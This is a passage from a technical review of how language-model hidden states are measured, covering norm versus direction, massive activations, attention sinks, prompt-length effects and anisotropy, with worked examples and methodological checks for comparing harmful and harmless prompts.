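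They applied these changes to every token at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Without any change, it was 4.107. They also tested grammar with 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", counting how often the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The unmodified model did so for 89.5% of the pairs.

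| Displacement | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Agreement drop, rescaling | Agreement drop, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

At a displacement of 1, rotation increased the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. On subject-verb agreement, rescaling did more damage than rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and norm have partly separate roles, and that the norm matters more for grammar.

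The result for the loss is roughly what we'd expect from the architecture, because rotating a hidden state changes the next sublayer's input and rescaling it doesn't. The displacements also soon become unequal. When both started at 5, they had grown by layer 15 to 35.9 for the rotated hidden states and 12.7 for the rescaled ones.

The agreement result is more surprising but harder to trust. A displacement of 5 by rotation raised perplexity on Wikipedia from about 61 to 2,600, yet lowered agreement accuracy by only 1.6 points. At a displacement of 10, the loss was 11.2. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8, so the rotated model predicted text worse than a uniform guess, but it still chose the correct verb form 77% of the time. This is possible because the two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, and much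 of the damage may affect both equally. But a model this damaged is weak evidence of how a working model uses its norms. Agreement results at a displacement of 1 or 2 would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give any.

### Weaknesses of the matched test

The rotations went in random directions, and in 1,024 dimensions a random direction has a cosine of about 0.03 with any particular concept direction. A displacement of 5 therefore moves the hidden state by only about 0.16 along that concept, so the experiment measures sensitivity to diffuse noise. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the direction of rotation affects how much perplexity rises. They kept the norm and the concept's cosine fixed and rotated the rest of the hidden state by 0.2 radians, or about 11°. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they rotated toward random directions, and by 32% to 43% when they rotated toward principal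 components, the directions along which hidden states vary most.

To study refusal, a researcher could rotate hidden states toward the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, and count how often the model refuses. Rescaling the original hidden states so that they move the same Euclidean distance would show whether changing the norm alone can have a similar effect.

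Vardhan and Teja explain the damage to agreement by saying that the norm encodes a word's depth in the parse tree, which is the number of grammatical links between the word and the root of the sentence. The correlation between norm and depth was 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% (0.14²) of the variation in norms. They report that rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.04, while rotation left it at 0.13. The design nearly guarantees this result, because rescaling randomly adds δ to the norm or subtracts it, and rotation keeps the norm the same. The result therefore isn't evidence that the model used the correlation to choose verbs.

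Increasing the norm of a hidden state makes it harder for later updates to overwrite, and decreasing the norm has the opposite effect. Averaging the results over both changes hides this difference. Repeated decreases of the same size also remove a growing fraction of the remaining norm. If the updates between them didn't affect the norm, four decreases of 5 would take a hidden state of norm 20 to zero. Reporting increases and decreases separately would show which of them causes the damage.

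At the largest displacement, 20, rescaling may reverse the hidden state's direction. The paper gives typical norms of 15 to 25 for these layers. Reducing a norm of 15 by 20 multiplies the hidden state by −0.33.

The same displacement also rotates some tokens' hidden states much more than others. According to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), the norm at the first position in Pythia-410M is up to 42 times the norm at other positions, with the peak at layer 9. If the other hidden states have a norm of 20, the first could have a norm of about 840. A perpendicular displacement of 5 would then rotate an ordinary hidden state by 14° and the first by only 0.3°.

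### OPT, TinyLlama and the size of the displacement

The loss result holds in some other models but not all. At a displacement of 2, rotation did 23 times as much damage as rescaling in Pythia-410M, 57 times as much in Pythia-1.4B and 33 times as much in Meta's OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, however, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation.

Vardhan and Teja suspect that TinyLlama behaves differently because it uses RMSNorm, while the other models use LayerNorm. That seems unlikely to be a sufficient explanation, because both cancel a rescaling of their input. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but Gupta and colleagues found that this changes most models' hidden states very little.

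Another possibility is that a displacement of 2 was much larger relative to the norms of TinyLlama's hidden states. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared a Llama model with a Pythia model and GPT-J at five layers, and found that norms were 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in Pythia and GPT-J. If TinyLlama's norms are similarly small, a displacement that shortens a hidden state by a tenth in Pythia could halve one in TinyLlama, or even make it point the opposite way. Nobody has shown that this caused the reversal. In Pythia, larger displacements narrowed the gap between rotation and rescaling but didn't reverse it.

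Dividing the displacement by the norm would solve this problem. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) similarly sets steering strength to a fraction of the typical norm at each layer to compare models of different sizes. In the matched test, setting δ = c‖x‖ for each hidden state simplifies both formulas. Rescaling then multiplies the hidden state by 1 ± c, and rotation turns it by arccos(1 − c²/2). With c = 0.25, the test multiplies every hidden state in every model by 0.75 or 1.25, or turns it by 14°.

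### What "LayerNorm-mediated" damage can mean

Vardhan and Teja also tried to trace how the damage spreads through Pythia-410M. They saved the attention modules' outputs from a normal run and substituted them during a run with altered hidden states. This undid 28% of the increase in loss caused by rotation and 15% of the increase caused by rescaling. Substituting saved LayerNorm outputs instead undid 14% of the increase for rotation and 30% for rescaling. They conclude that rotation acts largely through attention, and rescaling partly through LayerNorm.

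LayerNorm cancels any rescaling of the hidden state, so the sublayers don't receive the altered norm. But the next update is added to the rescaled hidden state in the wrong proportion, so the sum has the wrong direction, and the next LayerNorm passes this error on to the sublayer that follows.

In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) treat this as a design flaw. Normalization removes a token's norm from the layer's input, so the layer can only match its updates to the average norm. Its updates will be too weak for unusually long hidden states and too strong for unusually short ones. They built a transformer that scales each update by the norm of the hidden state it is added to, so that the new direction depends only on the old direction. Scaling alone made training unstable, so they also removed the part of each update that lies along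 the hidden state.

Their design outperformed standard transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. A language model can therefore work well even when the norm doesn't affect how far each update turns the hidden state. Their model still tracks the norm separately and uses it to set how sharply the final predictions favor the most likely tokens.

A smaller experiment also suggests that the norm matters because of the running sum. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), a two-layer model made of LayerNorm and attention, with no running sum, easily learned to ignore the scale of its input. A full transformer had to compensate for the running sum by producing attention outputs longer than the hidden states they were added to.

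The percentages from the repair experiments don't support two separate pathways very well. Repairing the LayerNorm outputs should also correct the attention and MLP outputs. Yet for rotation, it undid only half as much damage as repairing attention alone. The MLPs may partly correct a rotated hidden state, in which case giving them the original input would prevent the correction. For rescaling, 70% of the damage remained even though every sublayer in layers 8 to 15 received the correct input, so that damage must come from the altered running sum passed to later layers.

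### Euclidean movement and correct reasoning

The most direct evidence against cosine distance comes from Furuya and Tanimura, in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, who predict whether a model's answer is correct from how far its hidden states move. For token t at layer ℓ, they define two distances:

movement over time = ‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t − 1, ℓ)‖

movement between layers = ‖h(t, ℓ) − h(t, ℓ − 1)‖

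The StALT score is a weighted average of the movement over time. For each token, the layers with the largest movement between layers get the most weight. The weights come from a softmax function, which exponentiates the distances and scales the results to add up to one. Euclidean distances between hidden states are often large, so the softmax usually gives nearly all the weight to a single layer. For the Qwen3 models, dividing the distances by 10 before applying the softmax changed the results by at most 0.0001.

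They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, StALT had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for three Qwen3 reasoning models. A plain average of Euclidean movement over time had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82. When they replaced the Euclidean distance in that average with cosine similarity, the AUROC fell to 0.16 to 0.19.

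Most of this gap is a matter of sign. Cosine similarity is high when the hidden state barely moves, while Euclidean distance is high when it moves a lot. An AUROC of 0.17 for similarity means an AUROC of 0.83 for cosine distance, because reversing the order of the scores turns each value into one minus itself. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the results for movement over time are:

| Test | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity, as reported | Cosine distance |
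|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and technology | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Euclidean distance still does better on four of the five tests, but only by about 0.04. Cosine similarity appears to succeed on models without reasoning training for the same reason. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, cosine similarity scored 0.65 and Euclidean movement scored 0.39. In that model, the hidden states moved less for correct answers by either measure.

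Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the signal lies "primarily in the magnitude of hidden-state movement". This magnitude is the length of the difference between two hidden states, not the norm of either one, and it depends on both the change in norm and the angle between them. A 30° turn with no change in norm moves a hidden state of norm 100 by 52 and one of norm 200 by 104. The small advantage of Euclidean distance could therefore come from changes in norm between tokens, the overall size of the norms, or the way these combine with the angle. Scoring the change in norm, the average norm and the angle separately would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't do so.

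Answer length is another complication. Counting tokens and predicting that shorter answers are correct gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 on GSM8K for the same three models, about as good as StALT. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, StALT still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, so length isn't the whole explanation there.

### Studies that measure the norm itself

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, make a stronger case that the norm carries information, because they measure it separately from the angle. In Qwen3 models, hidden states had larger norms when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. In the last quarter of the layers of three Qwen3 models and one Llama model, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the model's uncertainty about the next token. They report higher correlations, of 0.84 to 0.88, between the norm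 and the activity of sparse autoencoder features linked to reasoning. But they calculate those correlations across all the layers, and both quantities rise toward the end of the model, so the correlations would be high even if the norm had no particular connection with reasoning.

In the last quarter of the layers, they also multiplied hidden states with unusually large norms by 0.1. This harmed performance much more than doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen hidden states. But the hidden states with large norms were also moved further, since one of norm 400 moves by 360 and one of norm 100 by only 90. The tokens with large norms also included words like "if" and "but", which help to structure an argument, and disrupting those might do more harm whatever their norms were. The experiment supports using the norm to find important tokens, but not the claim that the model depends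 on their norms being large. Rotating the same hidden states by the same distance, which would leave their norms unchanged, would help to test that claim.

Zhang and colleagues also used norms to choose among several answers to a problem. They summed the norms over all of an answer's tokens and the later two thirds of the layers, then picked the answer with the largest total. An answer twice as long gets roughly twice the total, so this method partly selects for length. An average per token would better separate the effect of the norm from that of length.

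In a much smaller model, the norm outperformed some measures of direction. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) used prompts designed to cause three types of hallucination. The model was GPT-2-small, according to the follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026). Prompts that asked for unfamiliar combinations of ideas produced lower norms than the others, and the difference had the same sign in 19 of 20 runs. Two measures based on direction showed statistically significant differences in at most three runs. Both summarize how a hidden state relates to clusters of word vectors, so they discard most of the information in the direction. A probe trained on the full direction might have separated the prompts as well as the norm did.

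## Checking the norms before using Euclidean distance

Even when the norm carries useful information, it also depends on the layer, the token's position in the prompt and, if a researcher averages over tokens, the prompt's length. Differences in any of these can produce a large Euclidean distance between the hidden states of prompts with similar meanings, so it is worth checking the norms before interpreting the distances.

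### Growth with depth

In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured norms in a range of open models and found that they often grow exponentially from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, making it almost five times as large (1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9). *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) also found growth in newer models. Across the layers it analyzed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. The slower growth in Gemma-2-2B fits its design, which normalizes each sublayer's output and so limits how much one update can add.

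The norm would grow somewhat even if the updates were independent. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that the sum of L independent updates of equal length has a norm proportional to √L. That would give a factor of only 2.9 between layers 5 and 41, so GPT-2 XL's later updates must be longer or point partly along the existing sum. The paper's explanation is that a layer has to write a longer update to have much effect on a sum that has already grown, which makes the sum grow further. StefanHex and TurnTrout offer a related guess that a sublayer can't easily erase an old feature exactly, because it receives only the normalized hidden state, but can outweigh that feature by writing new ones slightly larger.

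Not every model follows this pattern. In some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, the norm fell in the later layers. In one configuration, Figliolia and Millidge's redesigned transformer had norms about 120 times smaller than a standard transformer's. The growth therefore needs to be measured in each model.

### What the growth does to Euclidean distance

If two hidden states have the same norm r and a cosine similarity of c, the Euclidean distance between them is r√(2(1 − c)). So if c stays the same from layer to layer, the distance grows in proportion to the norm.

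Schulte and Rügamer (2026) found something close to this in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three models and compared the last token's hidden states. Distances between neighboring prompts grew with depth, and the norms followed a similar curve. But average cosine similarity stayed around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. By the formula, a typical pair of prompts is about 1.3r apart in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.6r apart in Pythia, whatever the layer.

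Their plots leave out the last layer, because the hidden states there had already gone through the model's final normalization. Anyone who plots that layer with the others will see an abrupt change caused by the normalization rather than the prompts.

The arrangement of the prompts can change even when the average stays flat, since prompts on one topic could move closer together while prompts on different topics move apart. Schulte and Rügamer's other results suggest that the arrangement does change. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbors became more alike. Multiplying every hidden state by the same factor would leave the ratio between two distances unchanged, so growing norms explain why the distances increased but not why their ratios changed.

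*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (ICML 2026) compared hidden states for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and prompts made of random tokens. Raw Euclidean distances generally grew with depth in every group, including the random tokens, and the study attributes this mainly to norm growth that all the prompts share. An increase in distance with depth is therefore not evidence that the model is processing the prompts' meaning.

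When the study used centered cosine distance, which subtracts an average hidden state before measuring the angle, differences between topics became visible. Centering leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so the two measures must have given different results because cosine distance ignores the lengths of the centered vectors. This comparison doesn't show whether cosine distance would reveal topics without centering.

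Shared growth is mainly a problem for comparisons between layers. Within one layer, it multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it doesn't change which prompts are closest together. Norms within a layer may also be fairly uniform, especially in large models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* found that the spread of the norms, relative to their average, shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. But a few tokens in each prompt can have extreme norms.

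### The first token

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of coordinates in hidden states take extremely large values. The paper calls a single coordinate an "activation", and counts it as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama-2-7B, the largest magnitude was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. If the 4,096 coordinates of an ordinary hidden state follow a bell curve centered on zero with that median magnitude, its norm is about 19, so a single coordinate of 2,600 would make a hidden state more than 100 times longer than an ordinary one.

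In Llama-2-7B, these massive values always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They carried almost no information about the particular prompt, because they barely changed from one text to another. Across 100 texts, the largest had an average of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the values to zero, the model stopped working, but setting them to their averages did no measurable harm.

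Their main known effect is on attention. An attention module has several heads that work in parallel, and each head spreads a total weight of one over the tokens so far. Many heads give most of this weight to the first token, even when it means nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the sink absorbs weight that isn't useful on other tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the first token received more than 30% of the attention, on average, in 99% of heads for natural text and 91% for random tokens.

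The first token's hidden state can't contain information about the rest of the prompt, because each hidden state depends only on its own token and those before it. Many models begin every text with the same marker, so its hidden state is identical for every prompt.

Massive activations also appear and disappear at particular layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one or two early sublayers that add the huge values to the running sum. The values stay there until one or a few late sublayers cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear over layers 35 and 36. If a Euclidean distance includes tokens with massive activations, it may jump at the same layers. A researcher looking for the layer where a model recognizes harmful requests could easily mistake this jump for a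 sign of that recognition.

Using only the last token usually avoids the problem. In Llama-2-7B, however, the last token of "Write a poem about dogs." is also the first period, so it would probably have massive activations if the researcher entered the sentence without a chat template. "How do dogs sleep?" has no period, so the two hidden states could be hundreds of units apart because of punctuation. If most harmful prompts in a dataset are questions and most harmless ones are instructions, the effect of punctuation would look like a difference between harmful and harmless content. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in Llama-2-13B and GPT-2, but in Mistral-7B and Phi-2 they also found them at punctuation and at words such as "and" or "of".

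### Averaging over tokens

When the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than the others, the average over all tokens depends mostly on the prompt's length. Suppose that the first token has the same hidden state in every prompt, with norm 1,000, and that all other tokens have norm 10 and point in unrelated directions. In a 10-token prompt, the first token contributes a vector of norm 1,000/10 = 100 to the average. The other nine partly cancel and together contribute a vector of norm 10 × √9/10 = 3. In a 20-token prompt, these contributions have norms of 50 and about 2.2.

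The two averages point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, although apart from the first token the prompts have nothing in common. The Euclidean distance between them is √(50² + 3² + 2.2²), or about 50, and nearly all of it comes from the difference in length. The table gives the results for other lengths:

| Prompt lengths (tokens) | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Euclidean distance without the first token |
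|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.999 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.999 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.999 | 50.1 | 4.0 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.985 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

One extra token more than doubles the distance between two short prompts. In general, for prompts of m and n tokens and a first-token vector F, length alone contributes a distance of

‖F‖ × |1/m − 1/n|

This shrinks quickly as the prompts get longer, but for prompts of 100 and 200 tokens it still accounts for most of the distance. Cosine distance doesn't help, because it makes every pair of prompts look nearly identical. Without the first token, cosine similarity is about 0 in every row, which is correct for unrelated content.

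*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared words in models that included Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini. Averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, even random ones, because a single early token dominated the average. The study excluded the first position from then on.

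Removing the first token doesn't make averages independent of length. Averaging cancels whatever differs between tokens and keeps whatever they share, so longer prompts end up closer to the model's overall average. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive an approximate formula for two prompts of m and n tokens:

average cosine similarity ≈ 1/√((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

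Here ρ is the squared norm of a token's typical deviation from the shared average vector, divided by the squared norm of that average vector. They tested the formula on random vectors for which ρ is about 41. At that value, the expected cosine similarity is 0.20 between two 10-token prompts and 0.71 between two 100-token prompts, even though every token is random.

Hidden states are more anisotropic the more they tend to point the same way. Mitra and Kumar's formula implies that length affects cosine similarity most at intermediate levels of anisotropy, although they say that the effect gets stronger as anisotropy increases. If hidden states are extremely anisotropic, ρ is tiny and cosine similarity is close to 1 at any length. If they hardly share a direction, ρ is huge and cosine similarity is close to 0 for prompts of ordinary length.

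They also looked for the effect in real models, using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python and three other languages. In four code models, the ratio of the solutions' lengths explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how close the other languages seemed to Python. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio of translated sentences explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English and French, and 33% between English and German. These are correlations, and texts that differ in length may also differ in content, but averaging alone produced the effect in random vectors.

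Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing cosine similarity with centered kernel alignment, which in their setup compares matching tokens in parallel texts. Harmful and harmless prompts are rarely translations of each other, so this recommendation is of little use for comparing them. Their advice to match lengths and report token counts is easier to follow.

### A Pythia experiment that may have measured prompt length

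An informal experiment on Pythia-1.4B, posted online in April 2026, found a pattern much like the one in the table. It averaged the hidden states of safe and harmful prompts over all tokens, including the first, at each of the model's 24 layers. Cosine similarity between the two groups stayed above 0.99 until the final layer, while Euclidean distance peaked at 41.6 at layer 15. Safe prompts had larger norms than harmful ones until the final layers, and at layer 15 they were also more spread out. The post concluded that the model distinguishes the two groups by magnitude rather than direction, and that harmful prompts may converge on a "refusal region".

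These results are weak evidence for either conclusion. They come from one person's first day of work on one small model, Pythia-1.4B. That model was not trained to refuse requests, so there is little reason to expect it to have a refusal region.

If the harmful prompts were longer, averaging could explain most of the pattern. The first token contributes F/n to the average, so the shorter safe prompts would have larger norms. Their norms would also vary more, because F/n changes faster when n is small. Going from 10 to 12 tokens changes it by 0.017F, while going from 20 to 22 changes it by only 0.005F. The directions of the averages would stay nearly the same.

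Pythia-1.4B has massive activations. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) found that its largest coordinate is 2,350 times the median. Under the bell-curve estimate used for Llama-2-7B, a hidden state with that coordinate would be about 35 times longer than an ordinary one. Averages over 10 and 20 tokens would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even if the other tokens were unrelated. Across the Pythia models, massive activations were much smaller in the last one or two layers than in the middle ones, which fits the fall in cosine similarity at the final layer.

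They were also smaller in the first few layers, so the first token probably doesn't explain the high cosine similarity there. Pythia's hidden states tend to point in similar directions anyway. Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine similarity of 0.8 between single tokens in the larger Pythia-6.9B. This corresponds to ρ = 0.25 in Mitra and Kumar's formula, and averaging over 20 tokens would raise the similarity to 0.99.

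This explanation is easy to test by counting the tokens and measuring the first token's norm. For length alone to produce a distance of 41.6, that norm would have to be about 830 if the typical lengths were 10 and 20 tokens, or about 2,500 if they were 10 and 12. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show whether any difference remained.

### Checks to run

The most useful plot shows the median norm at each layer, with a separate line for each token position. The lines for ordinary tokens usually form a band that rises with depth. If the first token has massive activations, its norm jumps far above the band in an early layer and stays there until it drops back near the last layer. Massive activations at punctuation are harder to see in this plot because punctuation falls at different positions in different prompts, but they will show up in a list of the tokens with the largest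 norms at a middle layer. The plot and the averages should exclude padding tokens, which software adds to make prompts equally long.

If the first token stands out, researchers should leave it out of the average but keep it in the model's input. If they deleted it from the input, the next token would become the first and would probably develop massive activations instead. Leaving the first token out of the average loses no information about the rest of the prompt, because its hidden state can't contain any. Leaving out punctuation and other later tokens may lose some information, because they can draw on the text before them, so it is safer to report results both with and without them.

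Prompt lengths should then be matched, for example by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same number of tokens. If the dataset is too small for that, the harmless prompts can be split into a short half and a long half as a control. If the two halves are as far apart as the harmful and harmless prompts, length might explain the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. Length can matter even when the comparison uses only one token. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, Mitra and Kumar found that caption length explained 21% of the variation in a similarity score based on the caption's final token, though longer captions also contain more content.

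To compare distances from different layers, researchers should divide each distance by the typical norm at its layer. Naihin and Stambler report an average norm in Qwen3-8B of about 58 at layer 9 and about 407 at layer 27, so a distance of 40 is 69% of the norm at layer 9 and 10% at layer 27. If distance rises across layers but becomes flat after this division, norm growth explains the rise. The median norm is a better divisor than the mean, which a few massive activations can inflate. If the hidden states are averages, the divisor should be the median norm of those averages. Dividing by one number for the whole layer preserves the differences in norm between prompts, which dividing each hidden state by its own norm would remove.

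## Correcting for a shared direction and for outlier dimensions

Cosine distance avoids the problems that come from the norm, but in many models the hidden states of unrelated texts point in nearly the same direction, so all cosine distances are close to zero and real differences are easy to miss. A few coordinates often cause most of this similarity in direction, and they can dominate Euclidean distance too. Researchers correct for this by moving the origin or rescaling the coordinates, but some of these corrections can erase the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, or produce one that isn't there.

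### How a shared vector compresses cosine distance

Anisotropy is the degree to which hidden states point the same way. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity of random pairs. This average is 0 when the directions cover the space evenly and close to 1 when they nearly coincide.

Suppose that the average hidden state is (100, 5) for harmful prompts and (100, −5) for harmless ones. Their dot product is 9,975 and each has a squared norm of 10,025, so their cosine similarity is 0.995 and their cosine distance is only 0.005. Subtracting the overall average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 5) and (0, −5), which point in opposite directions and so have the maximum cosine distance, 2. The subtraction changes the cosine distance because it moves the origin, but the Euclidean distance is 10 both before and after.

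To see how much a shared vector compresses cosine distance in general, write two hidden states as m + u and m + v. Here m is the shared vector, with norm M, and u and v are perpendicular to it, both with norm s. Then

cosine distance(m + u, m + v) = s²/(M² + s²) × cosine distance(u, v)

In the example, the factor is 25/10,025, or about 0.0025, which turns a distance of 2 into 0.005. If M and s are the same for every hidden state, the factor is the same for every pair, so the shared vector shrinks the distances without changing their order.

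The order can change when u and v have different lengths. If M is much larger than both, the raw cosine distance is approximately

‖u − v‖² / (2M²)

This is the squared Euclidean distance between the hidden states, divided by a constant. So in a strongly anisotropic model, raw cosine distance can rank pairs in nearly the same order as Euclidean distance, as long as the hidden states differ little along m. Cosine distance compares u and v by angle alone only after m is subtracted.

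When cosine similarities are all close to 1, rounding can hide the differences between them. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.995 and 0.996 round to the same number. It is safer to convert the hidden states to 32-bit numbers before computing their cosine similarity.

### Measurements from GPT-2 to current models

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in three early language models. In GPT-2, random pairs of words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average similarity of random pairs at the same layer. If random pairs average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average.

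*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of correction. Unrelated questions had an average similarity above 0.90 in several Qwen models. Subtracting a baseline makes layers and models easier to compare, but it lowers every similarity within a layer by the same amount, so it can't change which prompts are closest together.

Current models are often at least as anisotropic as GPT-2. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested 21 models from five families. Average similarity exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model and reached 0.99 in some layers of Qwen3, although it dipped to 0.57 partway through XGLM-4.5B. In most families, average similarity fell sharply in the last two layers. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in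 Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) found averages of 0.74 to 0.97 across the layers of CodeLlama and 0.84 to 0.95 across those of Qwen2.5-Coder.

These figures depend on which hidden states the researchers compare. Diera and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of each program, which raises similarity. Schulte and Rügamer used only last tokens and found an average similarity of about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Prompts in a chat template all end with the same markers, so the average similarity of their last hidden states is probably higher than 0.2. A figure is reliable only if it is measured on the prompts and tokens a researcher intends to compare.

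It is quick to compute. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, point out that there is no need to compare every pair. If S is the sum of n hidden states after each has been scaled to norm one, their average cosine similarity is

(‖S‖² − n) / (n² − n)

Diera and colleagues also report the norm of the average hidden state divided by the average norm. If all the norms are equal, the square of this ratio is approximately the average cosine similarity. Their figures fit this well. The lowest ratio in CodeLlama was 0.85, whose square is 0.72, and the lowest average similarity was 0.74.

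### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

An older explanation attributes anisotropy to rare words. Training repeatedly pushes the vectors of tokens that didn't come next away from the model's hidden states, and rare tokens are rarely pushed toward them. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes, which have no rare words in their vocabularies. These models were anisotropic too, as were most transformers for speech and images. Even an untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more similar. The evidence supports only a strong tendency, however, because two of the image models had low similarity throughout.

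The Pythia family is the main counterexample to the claim that a transformer's last hidden states must be anisotropic. Machina and Mercer found an average similarity of only 0.14 in Pythia-6.9B after the final normalization. But the same measurements show high similarity in the middle layers of Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, followed by a sharp drop near the end, so the result is little help when comparing middle layers.

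Machina and Mercer suspect that the large Pythia models benefit from separate vocabulary matrices for input and output. GPT-NeoX-20B also has separate matrices but was noticeably less isotropic, so this can't be the whole explanation. Training choices may also matter. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) attributes part of the anisotropy in token embeddings (the initial vectors assigned to tokens) to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models.

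### Far from the origin, or stretched in a few directions

Some papers use "anisotropy" to mean something else. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the average hidden state and then calculates the share of the variance that lies along the most variable direction. This measures how stretched the hidden states are, while the average cosine similarity mostly measures how far they are from the origin compared with their spread.

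A model's hidden states can share a common direction without having most of their variance in a few directions. In the data from Holmström and colleagues, OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. But explaining 98% of the variance took 3,477 of 4,096 principal components in OPT-6.7B, and no more than two in Qwen3-8B. Subtracting the average hidden state would remove most of the anisotropy in OPT-6.7B, but one or two directions would still dominate in Qwen3-8B.

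Extreme values in a few coordinates are a likely cause of the stretching. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), coordinates reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two principal components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, coordinates reach only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of components to account for the same share. First-token activations can cause stretching by themselves, so researchers should exclude the first token before measuring the stretching.

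### A few coordinates can dominate both distances

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traced the anisotropy of four early models to individual coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum in which coordinate i supplies the term xᵢyᵢ/(‖x‖ ‖y‖). Averaging each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens shows how much each coordinate contributes to the average similarity. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13%. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.6%. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates together supplied 97%. With the five largest contributors removed, average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model.

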